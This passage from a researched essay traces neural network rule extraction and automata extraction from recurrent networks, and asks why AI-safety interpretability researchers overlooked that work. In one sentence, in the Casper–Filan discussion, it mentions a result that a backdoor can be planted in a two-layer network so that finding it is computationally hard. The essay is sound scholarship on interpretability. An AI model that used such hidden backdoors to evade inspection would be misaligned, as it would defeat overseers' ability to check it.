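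Craven also tested Trepan with parts removed. When it sampled its extra inputs evenly from all possible values instead of from a model of the data, fidelity on realistic test cases fell considerably on three of six problems. Trepan's success depends partly on concentrating on likely inputs. A high fidelity score doesn't guarantee that Trepan matches the network on unusual inputs, whereas each of Thrun's proven rules holds for every input in its region.

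### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates its hidden state, the vector of its hidden activations, after each symbol it reads. If the network has learned a simple language (a set of permitted strings), a finite-state automaton may be able to describe what it does. In the early 1990s, Watrous and Kuhn extracted such automata for simple languages of 0s and 1s in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, at about the same time as Giles and colleagues. MIPS, a 2024 system that writes programs from trained networks, also turns hidden states into a finite-state machine.

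State vectors vary continuously, so researchers first had to divide the space of vectors into a finite number of regions. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes the method that Omlin and Giles published in 1996, which splits the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. Starting from the network's initial state, the method feeds in each possible symbol and records which region the state vector moves to. It repeats this from every new region until it finds no more. Each region becomes a state of the automaton, and the first vector to reach a region determines where that state leads and whether it accepts the string.

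As an illustration, imagine a network that accepts every string of 0s and 1s that does not contain "000". Its state is a single number, which starts at 0.05. It rises to 0.35 after one 0, to 0.65 after two in a row and to 0.95 after three, where it stays. A 1 returns it to 0.05 unless it has already reached 0.95. Dividing the range into four intervals gives this automaton:

| State | Interval | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepts? |
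|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.25 | B | A | Yes |
| B | 0.25 to 0.5 | C | A | Yes |
| C | 0.5 to 0.75 | D | A | Yes |
| D | 0.75 to 1 | D | D | No |

The automaton accepts the string "1001" because the string takes it from A through A, B and C and back to A. It rejects "10001", which leads to D.

The method can instead divide the range into only two intervals, below and above 0.5. From the starting value of 0.05, a 0 leads to 0.35 and a 1 leads back to 0.05, both in the lower interval. The method finds no new region and stops. For the same network, it now returns an incorrect automaton with one state, which accepts every string, including "000".

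A finer division avoids this error but creates many more regions. Omlin and Giles demonstrated their method on networks with eight hidden units, which have 256 regions when q is 2. With the same q, a network with 50 hidden units has more than a quadrillion. Other researchers grouped observed state vectors with clustering algorithms, but these usually need the number of clusters in advance. Weiss and colleagues point out that both approaches fix the division before extraction begins and cannot detect that it is too coarse. Researchers generally tried several settings and kept the automaton that looked best.

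### Kolen's objection

Kolen made a more basic criticism in *Fool's Gold*, presented at NIPS in 1993, arguing that the way researchers divided the space could create the machine they believed they had found.

Kolen began with the definition of a state in automata theory, where two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Extraction methods instead group state vectors that are close together, but in some systems, points that start close together move apart exponentially. One of Kolen's examples doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part, while an observer records which third of the range the number is in. The records for starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 are identical for seven steps, but at the eighth the numbers are 0.8 and 0.056, in the top and bottom thirds.

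Kolen showed that a small recurrent network could behave in the same way. A thousand state vectors that started within 0.01 of a common point had spread over the network's whole range of behaviour after 50 steps. An automaton that treats such a cluster as one state cannot predict what happens next. The deterministic network therefore appears to behave randomly, and grouping states into smaller clusters only delays the problem.

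The second argument concerns a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks its position at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. Kolen considered the language of all such sequences from points moving at different speeds. No finite-state automaton can recognise this language, because the runs can be of any length and the automaton would have to keep count of the r's. It needs a more powerful kind of grammar, called context-free. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the language becomes context-sensitive, a still more complex class. Changing the observer's categories changes the class of language even though the movement stays the same. Kolen concluded that it is "the researcher's bias" that makes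 a continuous system equivalent to a finite-state automaton.

The first argument is the more serious problem for extraction in practice, but only for networks whose nearby states separate. The circle example relies on combining many speeds. A point moving at one fixed speed produces at most three different sequences per turn with two regions, or seven with three, and a finite-state automaton can handle either case. Someone extracting an automaton is usually studying one network, so the example does not show that the complexity class of the result would depend on how the space is divided into regions.

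Kolen did not reject extraction for every purpose. If researchers train a network only to obtain an automaton and then discard the network, its actual dynamics may not matter. Zhou later drew a similar distinction between finding a good classifier and understanding a network.

One response was to make networks behave more like automata. Das and Mozer agreed that continuous states are a poor match for discrete machines, and designed a network that pulls its state vectors into clusters during training. Nearly three decades later, *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022) still shaped networks for this purpose. The approach makes the automaton more faithful, but like MofN it needs a specially prepared network.

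Craven wrote in 1996 that researchers had studied automata extraction in depth but had not applied it successfully to real-world problems. By 2005 there was enough work for Henrik Jacobsson to publish a review, *Rule extraction from recurrent neural networks*, with its own taxonomy. According to the database ModelDB, the review cites Kolen's paper and Craven and Shavlik's 1994 paper, so the field knew of both the objection and the idea of learning from queries. Jacobsson also developed CrySSMEx, an extraction algorithm that needs no information about the network's weights or how its units are connected. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, applied it to a network trained to predict language.

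### Learning an automaton from the network's answers

Kolen had remarked in passing that efficient algorithms for learning finite automata already existed, citing Angluin's 1987 work. Weiss and colleagues used Angluin's algorithm, L\*, with a trained recurrent network as its teacher. They believed they were the first to do so.

L\* uses two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language, and running the network on the string answers it. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is completely correct and, if it isn't, asks for a string it misclassifies.

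The algorithm distinguishes states by their future behavior, as Kolen's definition requires. In the "000" example, the network accepts both "0" and "00". Adding a 0 to each gives "00", which the network accepts, and "000", which it rejects. The two original strings must therefore lead to different states, however close their state vectors are.

Equivalence queries are much harder, since no one can check every possible string. Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer by comparing the automaton from L\* with a second one, built by dividing up the network's state space as Omlin and Giles had done. If the two automata classify a string differently, running the network on it shows which one is wrong about that string.

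Suppose L\* has found the four-state automaton above, while the second automaton still has only one region and so treats the state at the start and the state after one 0 as identical. In L\*'s automaton these states differ, because adding "00" to the first gives "00", which is accepted, and adding it to the second gives "000", which is rejected. The network classifies both strings the same way, so the method splits the region to separate the two state vectors. If the network had agreed with the second automaton instead, L\* would have received the misclassified string as a counterexample and revised its proposal. The method therefore divides the state space further only when the network's classifications show that the current division is too coarse.

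This removes much of the arbitrariness that Kolen criticised. Weiss and colleagues proved that concrete inputs to the network justify every separate state in the final automaton. But the researcher still chooses to describe the network as a finite automaton. Even when the two automata agree, both may differ from the network.

The first tests used the Tomita grammars, a standard set of seven languages that includes the "000" language. For each, the researchers trained a network with two layers of 100 hidden units, and the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. It also recovered the original language exactly in 36 of 54 further tests on randomly generated automata. Weiss and colleagues also tried Omlin and Giles's method, but after 1,000 seconds it had not produced a complete automaton for any of the networks they tried, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000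 states.

Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to recognise strings with balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can do this for unlimited nesting, because it would have to count the open parentheses. The extracted automata handled nesting up to a depth of eight and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of training strings. When the researchers searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata reached a depth of only two or three. Their extraction method also found an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted, even though that network had made no errors on about 44,600 training strings.

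Extraction worked very well for finding hidden errors in a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the method found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds.

However, it did not produce a usable description of the same network. The last automaton that L\* completed had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was almost random. Weiss and colleagues reported that whenever a network had failed to learn its intended language, the method soon found errors, built a large automaton and ran out of time. They suspected that no small automaton could represent what the email network had learned, much as Thrun had doubted that every network has a compact set of rules.

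## The view that separate venues, funding and training cut safety researchers off

When the Circuits thread began in 2020, researchers had been turning networks into rules, trees and automata for more than thirty years, and Weiss and colleagues had published their method only about two years earlier. The people who took up mechanistic interpretability may never have come across this work. Many of them entered through AI safety, which had its own forums, funders and training programmes. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT and a member of the community, argued in 2023 that its isolation was leading it to repeat other people's work. A year later Saphra and Wiegreffe, both NLP researchers, described the institutions behind that isolation.

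### Explaining a network as writing a program

Casper made this argument in a series of twelve forum posts, starting in February 2023 with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. Casper went over the argument again in an interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research.

The argument divides the work of explaining a network into two steps, coming up with a hypothesis about the mechanism and testing whether the network really works that way. Casper thought researchers were making progress on testing, and gave the example of causal scrubbing, a method from the safety organisation Redwood Research. As Neel Nanda explains in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024), the method replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference, then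 measures how much performance suffers. For example, if the hypothesis is that one component only records whether the previous word was "cat", the researcher can swap that component's activations between any two texts in which the previous word was "cat". If performance drops, the component was carrying something that the hypothesis left out.

Casper thought coming up with the hypothesis was much harder, and told Filan there are three ways to do it. Starting from a description of the task is something like program synthesis, starting from the network's inputs and outputs is program induction, and starting from its weights and activations is in effect translating from one programming language into another.

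Induction corresponds closely to the pedagogical methods of rule extraction, and translation to the decompositional methods. Trepan performs program induction, with decision trees as the programs, and MofN translates weights into M-of-N rules. If Casper was right about what mechanistic interpretability involves, rule extraction was directly relevant to it.

Casper also stressed that all three tasks are known to be difficult. Even translation between Python and Java, both designed to be readable, was only partly automatic and relied on many hand-written rules. Translating a network's weights should be harder because they are not readable.

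Filan was less sure. Someone studying a network can use the task, the outputs and the weights together, and partial tools might be enough. A type checker, for instance, catches certain errors in a program without working out everything the program does. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding whether a program's behaviour has a given property, but it doesn't rule out such narrower checks. Casper liked the idea but could not think of good examples for trained networks.

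Access to the weights does not guarantee success either. Filan mentioned a result showing that someone can plant a backdoor in a two-layer network so that finding it is as hard as a difficult graph problem, even for a person who can see every weight. Filan concluded that people should build networks with a structure that makes them easier to interpret. Towell and Shavlik, and Das and Mozer, had built such networks in the 1990s. Casper agreed with Filan and was surprised at how little work of this kind safety researchers were doing.

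Readers of the forum posts objected to the comparison with program synthesis. One called it "possible but far from obvious" that mechanistic interpretability requires program synthesis, and thought it far too strong to describe the field as reinventing that work. Another pointed out that almost any scientific explanation could count as a program, including the equations that predict how stars move across the sky. A label that broad doesn't help researchers choose what to read. The objections are weaker against the narrower comparison with rule extraction, whose decompositional methods are designed to turn a network's weights into a readable description.

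### Doing by hand what others had automated

Casper next argued that other researchers had already automated parts of the task, citing methods for extracting decision trees from networks, distilling networks into programs in small special-purpose languages, and translating networks into symbolic graphs that follow their mechanisms. Some of this research, including work in neurosymbolic AI, seemed to Casper ahead of the safety community on the community's own goals.

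Safety researchers were forming their hypotheses by hand. Casper thought this worked only because they chose tasks that a person could easily write a program to do, and such tasks don't need a neural network. Dangerous behaviour in an advanced system would probably have a more complicated mechanism. Casper concluded that automatic hypothesis generation was the only kind of mechanistic interpretability the community should prioritise, and suggested it might be time to turn to symbolic methods.

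Casper also gave researchers two trained networks, an image classifier and a one-layer transformer, and challenged them to recover the program that had labelled each network's training data. These were still toy problems, but the researchers had not picked them for being easy to explain.

One reply to the dismissal of toy problems was that, in many cases in science, solving them led to theories that helped with real ones. Casper accepted this in general, but answered that nobody would expect to make progress on program synthesis by having people write simple algorithms by hand. He added that work on toy problems should eventually produce useful engineering, and that six years of research on circuits had shown no clear trend in that direction. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to similar doubts about usefulness by citing research on attention mechanisms, which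 has led to many fundamental improvements. This is a good argument for analysing networks, but not specifically for starting with toy ones. The older rule-extraction literature would not have offered a way around toy problems, since much of it also relied on them, including the MONK's problems and the Tomita grammars.

Another reader thought full automation was too strict a requirement. People are good at forming hypotheses, so it may be enough if human labour grows far more slowly than network size.

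Casper's examples only weakly support the claim that safety researchers missed rule extraction. They date from 2018 to 2021, and Casper cites no rule extraction from the 1990s in the passage that lists them, despite arguing there for reading more widely. The older work may have been hard to find even for someone looking outside the community. Casper also conceded that neurosymbolic methods had not yet scaled up or proved very useful in practice, so it is unclear how much time they would have saved.

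The pessimism about automation now looks dated, but Casper's forecast that automation would become central has held up well. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) reported that AI models such as Claude and Gemini already carried out interpretability research when told to, and that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. However, this automation comes from general-purpose AI models, not the symbolic methods Casper had recommended.

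### Advice to read less

Casper's most direct evidence that the community is insular is personal observation. Casper had often heard people in the community advise junior researchers to start on projects instead of spending much time on the literature. Casper agreed that nothing replaces experience with projects, but warned that reading so little creates blind spots. Some members also divided the subject into mechanistic interpretability and "traditional interpretability", a term Casper found somewhat dismissive.

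No one seems to have counted how often this advice was given. Casper had helped write a 2022 survey of more than 300 works on the internals of networks, and used it as a rough measure of how much work lay outside the community. Of the survey's 21 subsections on research, one was about circuits, and only four drew significantly on work by safety researchers.

Casper's examples of duplicated work included superposition, which other researchers had studied under different names, and a method for detecting when a model's output is untrue. The method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activations. According to Casper, the paper that introduced the method did not engage with the existing research on probes.

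A missing citation does not prove that researchers were unaware of earlier work. One reader asked whether causal scrubbing duplicated Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts's work on causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple causal model faithfully summarises a more complex one. A member of the causal scrubbing team replied that they had known this work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it.

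Filan raised a similar point in the interview, and Casper agreed that the best-known papers probably came from researchers who were aware of related work. Casper thought the problem was in the wider community, which mostly discussed papers from a few laboratories and so overrated their methods. Casper admitted to being affected too, since nobody can read all of machine learning and safety researchers naturally start with what their colleagues are discussing.

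Others defended reinvention. One reader argued that working something out again teaches people how to find it, which they would not learn from being given the result. Casper, who posts as scasper, accepted that reframing can be productive but denied that it reliably is. Casper thought it had caused confusion in the case of superposition and cut researchers off from each other. On AXRP, Casper acknowledged that separate vocabularies can also enrich a subject. For example, Turing machines and the lambda calculus are very different definitions of computation that turned out to be equivalent, and computer scientists arguably learned more from having both.

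One commenter set a stricter test for showing that isolation had done harm. Casper would need to name a result presented as new that already existed in a particular earlier paper, or a confusion that could have been avoided. Groups within a field normally use different terms for the same thing, and with hindsight critics can almost always find an earlier version of an idea. The general resemblance between program synthesis and mechanistic interpretability does not meet that test.

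### Forums, chat servers and private workshops

Casper described the habits of the mechanistic interpretability community, while Saphra and Wiegreffe trace how it formed and call its separation from NLP interpretability a historical accident. The field began with image networks, where its aims were new. In 2021 it moved to language models, which other researchers were already studying with similar aims.

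Those researchers had been easy for the rest of machine learning to overlook. Saphra had found that in the 2020 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference. But NLP interpretability was well established in its own field. Its BlackboxNLP workshop was among the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, and in 2020 the ACL's main conference gave the subject its own track.

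Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They had often joined because of arguments that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models better could reduce it. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their research on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely published it in academic venues or even as preprints. Each group could easily misread the other's absence. Safety researchers may have assumed that NLP researchers were not interested, when many NLP researchers did not know the newer community existed.

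*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, supports part of this account. It describes itself as the first comprehensive review of the field, and the most accessible earlier introductions as "scattered in a blog or list format". All the introductions it lists date from 2018 or later.

Publishing on forums probably made researchers more likely to keep overlooking earlier work. Conference reviewers can require a paper to discuss that work before it appears, while forum readers can only point out the omission afterwards, as the reader who asked about causal abstraction did.

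Saphra and Wiegreffe add that some safety researchers argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI capabilities. The 2023 forum post they cite is more balanced than their summary suggests. It warned that understanding networks better could help people build more powerful ones, and reported that two recent papers on improving models had cited Anthropic's research on induction heads as a core motivation. But it also gave several reasons to publish, including that researchers outside AI safety might notice the field and join it. It recommended that researchers publish low-risk work widely, and first show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a small circle of trusted people.

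In comments included in the post, Nanda opposed secrecy and wanted a large field with significant participation from universities. Casper suggested that if a project was too risky to publish, it might often be better not to do it. Another forum post did encourage interpretability researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance AI capabilities. Some people therefore did fear publishing, but the evidence does not show that this was the community's usual position. Withholding results would also have limited what outsiders could learn from the community, but its members could still have read whatever they liked.

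### Training and money

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many people from outside machine learning entered interpretability through the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which began in 2021 and pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Nanda credits at least five of the papers on his recommended reading list to his own MATS groups, including studies of superposition, sparse autoencoders and activation patching. He supervised new researchers, worked with them on papers and recommended those papers to the next group. A gap in what a few mentors had read could therefore spread to much of the field.

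Saphra and Wiegreffe also report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Such grants could support researchers with no ties to a university department or an academic conference. But Saphra and Wiegreffe mainly describe money as bringing the communities together. Students wanted advisers and funders wanted people to fund, so NLP researchers had good reason to start calling their work mechanistic.

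More conventional training might not have introduced safety researchers to rule extraction. An NLP student would know probing research that someone who came through MATS might have missed, but might still not have read Towell and Shavlik, since rule extraction had been past its peak for two decades.

### Where the reading starts

Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022. Nanda's 2024 list of papers, for example, starts with Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits. Nanda says that the list favours recent work and does not follow academic norms about crediting whoever did something first. It was meant to get people with limited time up to speed, not to serve as a history of the field.

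A reader commenting on the first version of the list asked why it placed the 2022 survey that Casper had worked on under "the rest of interpretability", when the survey dealt with the internal structure of networks. The person who replied, apparently Nanda, admitted that he had "only vaguely skimmed" it and had the impression that much of it was not of interest. The survey was a guide to work outside the community, written with AI safety in mind. At least in this case, someone who influenced what newcomers read knew where to find the outside literature and had decided to leave most of it for later.

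University teaching has since adopted much the same canon. The key references in *Interpretability* (Minneker, 2026), a lecture for an NLP course, date from 2020 to 2024. Four of the five are papers by Anthropic researchers, and the fifth is a LessWrong post. The reading list for a Stanford course, *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI* (Ganguli), is broader. It includes reviews of mechanistic interpretability, a survey of explanation methods for NLP, and an article on the Shapley value, a way to divide credit for a prediction among the inputs.

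### Complaints of reinvention

As safety researchers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers did not know the earlier work on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote several of these complaints from social media. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a new paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations, but wrote that it failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years.

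Posts like these show that people were annoyed, but not how often they were right. Saphra and Wiegreffe also give an example that is easier to check, activation patching. In Nanda's illustration, a researcher wants to find where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, so they run the model on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and on "Babe Ruth plays the sport of". Copying an activation from one run into the other shows whether that activation changes the predicted sport. Because the prompts differ only in the athlete's name, the test separates the choice of sport from everything else the model must work out, such as that the text is in English.

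Activation patching is an important method in mechanistic interpretability. In 2022 Nanda credited it, in a leading guide to the field, to a paper from that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one of which Geiger and colleagues presented at BlackboxNLP, the main workshop on NLP interpretability. By 2024 Nanda was listing five names for activation patching and related techniques, and complained that researchers could not agree on one.

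### Closer contact since 2023

The two communities have become less separate. In 2023 the organisers of BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel discussion that addressed the divide. The following year ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, whose organisers included Nanda as well as Geiger and Mor Geva, who had both published at NLP venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe still found in 2024 that safety researchers preferred general machine learning conferences to specialised NLP ones. The ACL's preprint rules had been one deterrent, but the association had since changed them. By 2026 the ACL's proceedings included a survey of mechanistic interpretability as a practical way to improve models.

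Joint authorship has increased too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, safety organisations such as Apollo Research, and universities including Harvard and MIT. Casper and Nanda were both among them. The paper first appeared in January 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September.

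Charities are no longer the only large source of money outside the AI companies. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* reports that by early 2026 the start-up Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools to businesses, had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The two employees interviewed had come from the software company Palantir and the investment firm Two Sigma. Describing the field as a small circle of safety researchers living on grants fits the years up to about 2023 much better than the present.

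### Isolation from rule extraction

Nearly all of this evidence concerns isolation from NLP interpretability. The work that Belinkov wanted safety researchers to read was at most about five years old, and another critic pointed to a paper from 2014. None of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote is about rule extraction, and their history does not mention it. Reading lists that begin in 2020 or 2021 leave out rule extraction only because they leave out almost everything older.

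A short history of mechanistic interpretability in an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a more direct sign of this separation. Amodei writes that for decades the conventional wisdom was that it was impossible to understand what goes on inside a neural network, and that Olah was among the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for doing so. Yet Andrews and colleagues had published their taxonomy of rule extraction methods in 1995. Amodei may not have known of this work, or may have known of it but thought it never explained a whole network piece by piece, which was Olah's aim. Amodei also warns that the account is incomplete and coloured by personal experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

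The timing doesn't fit well with the view that separate institutions caused the gap. Olah worked at Google Brain and then OpenAI, two of the best-connected laboratories in machine learning, and had set out the aims of the circuits research by 2020. MATS began in 2021, and the forum culture that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe dates mostly from after the move to language models. These institutions can help explain why later recruits did not discover rule extraction, but not why the founders did not start from it.

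NLP interpretability researchers had open conferences, peer review and university training. If isolation was the main reason the safety community neglected rule extraction, NLP researchers should have used the older methods much more. One hint that they did is Saphra and Wiegreffe's claim that NLP researchers are more inclined than safety researchers to use automata theory. Their history cites work by Gail Weiss, who had extracted automata from recurrent networks with Goldberg and Yahav. A safety researcher who followed NLP conferences might have come across automata extraction that way. But the rest of the early NLP research in Saphra and Wiegreffe's account consists of probes, attention maps, word embeddings and studies of single neurons. NLP researchers don't seem to have built on rules or decision trees either, so isolation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

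## The view that the older methods had little to pass on

Perhaps the older methods were simply not much help to anyone studying modern networks, in NLP or in AI safety. This view rests on four premises:

- Rule extraction stated its rules in terms of named inputs, such as jacket colour, and images and text have none.
- Its methods assumed small networks, often with one hidden layer and nearly binary units.
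- The cost of extraction grew too fast for larger networks.
- Rules that match a network's behaviour need not describe its mechanism.

If all four claims are true, someone who set out in 2020 to explain an image or language model lost little by skipping thirty years of rule extraction papers. Much of the evidence for these claims comes from rule extraction researchers, who were open about the limits of their methods.

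### Rules about pixels

A condition such as "the second joint's angle is at most 90.5 degrees" means something to a reader, but "pixel 406 is brighter than 0.5" does not, because the same pixel can belong to an eye in one photograph and to the sky in the next. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) still required every input to be a category and suggested sorting numbers into ranges first. That works for age or income, but sorting a pixel's brightness into three ranges would not make rules about it easier to understand.

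Text is a less clear case, because words are readable on their own. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) mentions a 2017 method by Murdoch and Szlam that extracted rules from an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network then common in language processing.

The premise also rests on the false assumption that rules have to be about a network's inputs. Many of MofN's rules were about hidden units, and *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) did the same for image networks, describing each neuron by an M-of-N rule over the neurons that feed it. A rule's error is the average difference between its predictions and the neuron's actual state, and its complexity is its length when written out with only "and" and "or". By this measure "5 of 10" is very complex, since it expands into 252 combinations of five conditions. The method accepts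 more error in return for a simpler rule.

Such rules refer to lower neurons instead of pixels, so they help only a reader who knows what those neurons represent. MofN took these meanings from the rules used to build the network. Networks trained on images don't come with them, and finding them became a large part of mechanistic interpretability. Most of the older methods therefore did have little to pass on, since they provided a way to write rules about hidden units but not the meanings of those units.

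### DeepRED and the problem of depth

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen wrote in *DeepRED* (2016) that most decompositional methods could not handle more than one hidden layer, and that they knew of no algorithm explicitly tested on a deep network. A review, *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), lists 14 algorithms, of which only DeepRED is aimed at deep networks.

DeepRED extends CRED, a 2001 method by Sato and Tsukimoto for networks with one hidden layer. It deals with one class at a time:

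1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activation of every unit.
2. Use C4.5 to learn a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer, and turn the tree into rules. One might be "class 1 if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6".
3. Take each condition in these rules, such as h₂ > 0.5, and mark every training example by whether the condition holds. Learn a new tree that predicts the mark from the layer below.
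4. Repeat until the conditions concern only the network's inputs.
5. Merge the rules. Starting at the output, replace each condition with the rules that predict it, and delete contradictions and redundant conditions along the way.

Merging can multiply the rules quickly. If three rules lead to h₂ > 0.5 and four lead to h₁ ≤ 0.6, the single rule in step 2 becomes as many as 12, and the conditions in all of them need replacing at the next layer.

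Zilke and colleagues tried DeepRED on five networks, varying the tree settings, the amount of training data and the number of inputs they removed beforehand. Each run could use 10 gigabytes of memory and 24 hours:

| Problem | Units in each layer | Network's test accuracy | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784-10-5-2 | 98.8% | 4 of 21 |
| Letters | 16-40-30-26 | 97.3% | 26 of 36 |
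| Artificial problem I | 5-10-5-2 | 99.4% | 11 of 36 |
| Artificial problem II | 5-10-5-2 | 99.0% | 23 of 36 |
| XOR | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 100% | 12 of 12 |

About 46% of the runs failed, mostly because merging used up the memory. The digit network only had to tell the digit 1 from the others, but DeepRED could not process it until a separate step had removed the less important pixels. That network has 7,900 weights. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (Dao and Lee, 2020) puts ResNet, an image network from the same period, at around 50 million parameters, more than 6,000 times as many.

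When DeepRED did finish, looking inside the network sometimes helped. The XOR network outputs 1 when an odd number of its eight inputs are 1. Changing any one input flips the output, so no input is informative by itself. Zilke and colleagues compared DeepRED with a pedagogical baseline, a C4.5 tree trained on the inputs and the network's outputs. The baseline never did better than chance on new inputs. DeepRED was given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, and its rules reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

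It could do this because the network combines its inputs in stages. With four inputs, for example, the cases 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough to recover the whole function. They are only four of the 16 possible cases, but they include every combination of the first two inputs and every combination of the last two.

DeepRED had mixed results on the artificial problems. Problem I involves comparisons between inputs, such as x₃ > x₄, which decision trees express badly. DeepRED's best rules on that problem were more faithful than the baseline's and much shorter. Problem II suits decision trees, and the baseline did much better than DeepRED.

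### Units that are not on or off

The other half of the premise, that units must be nearly binary, was out of date by 1994, because Thrun's interval analysis works with activations anywhere in a range. But most decompositional methods kept the assumption, and it became a serious handicap after 2011, when researchers found that deep networks train better with rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs 0 when its net input is negative and the net input itself otherwise, so it has no fixed "on" value.

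Lal and Mithal designed NN2Rules for such units. Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. One hidden unit has the net input

4 × red + 1 × yellow + 1 × small + 2 × medium + 2 × big − 5

where each word stands for 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. For a yellow tomato the sum is always negative, so the unit outputs 0. For a red one the unit outputs 0 if the tomato is small and 1 if it is medium or big. NN2Rules stores a formula for each such case instead of a single on-or-off rule. It then combines the formulas from all the units and finds that the network calls a tomato ripe when it is red and not small.

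The extracted rules agree with the network on every possible input, including those it gets wrong. This improves on MofN and Trepan. In a test on data about cars, a simplified version of Trepan that made no extra queries reproduced only 38.5% of the network's errors.

Complete agreement can require a very long list, though. Lal and Mithal trained a network with two hidden layers, of six and three units, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. NN2Rules extracted 12,802 rules for "yes". Writing one rule for each distinct "yes" case in the training data would have taken only 1,793 rules, although those would not cover new cases. Keeping only the extracted rules that applied to at least one training example left 553, which still agreed with the network on 99.2% of test cases. On a nursery school admissions problem, the full list had only 280 rules.

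By 2022, neither depth nor the type of unit ruled out extraction in principle, but nine hidden units could still produce too many rules to read comfortably.

### How hard extraction is

A 1996 paper by Golea addressed the difficulty of rule extraction itself, apart from the heavy computation that SUBSET or DeepRED requires, which might reflect a poor choice of algorithm. According to Zhou, the paper showed that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is extracting rules directly from data. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the instance.

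This NP-hardness result supports the premise less than it first appears to. It applies to many cases, not all, and NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem, which may be rare in practice. The result also implies that extraction is comparable in difficulty to learning rules from data, which people routinely do with approximate methods.

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves a similar result for a smaller task, which is to find the smallest set of 1s in an accepted input that is enough for acceptance when all other variables are 0. The proof takes any logical formula over the variables x₁ to xₙ₋₁ and builds a classifier that accepts an input if the formula is true or if all n variables are 1. The task is then to find the smallest such set for the input made up entirely of 1s.

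If nothing can make the formula true, the classifier accepts no other input, and the smallest explanation contains all n variables. If some assignment makes it true, the classifier also accepts that assignment with xₙ set to 0, which has fewer 1s. A method that always found the smallest explanation quickly could therefore also be used to check quickly whether a formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem. The same hardness holds for decision lists, random forests and neural networks with binary inputs, so it is not a reason to single out rule extraction from networks.

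Checking a finished set of rules can be hard too. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that for semi-linear rules, whose conditions are linear inequalities, deciding whether a set is consistent or whether it covers every case is co-NP-hard.

Practical methods avoided these obstacles by accepting approximate answers or a narrower range of rules. Alexander and Mozer's templates fit plain "and" and "or" rules in time proportional to the number of a unit's inputs. Craven argued that Trepan scales to large networks and problems with many inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues still name search as the major problem for methods that test possible rules against the network. They also describe training penalties that reduce a network's dependencies, making it easier to turn into rules.

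The length of the extracted rule sets is a more serious obstacle than the time it takes to extract them, because a faster algorithm would not make 12,802 rules easier to read. Dao and Lee say rule extraction is hard to scale because complex rules are hard to keep track of.

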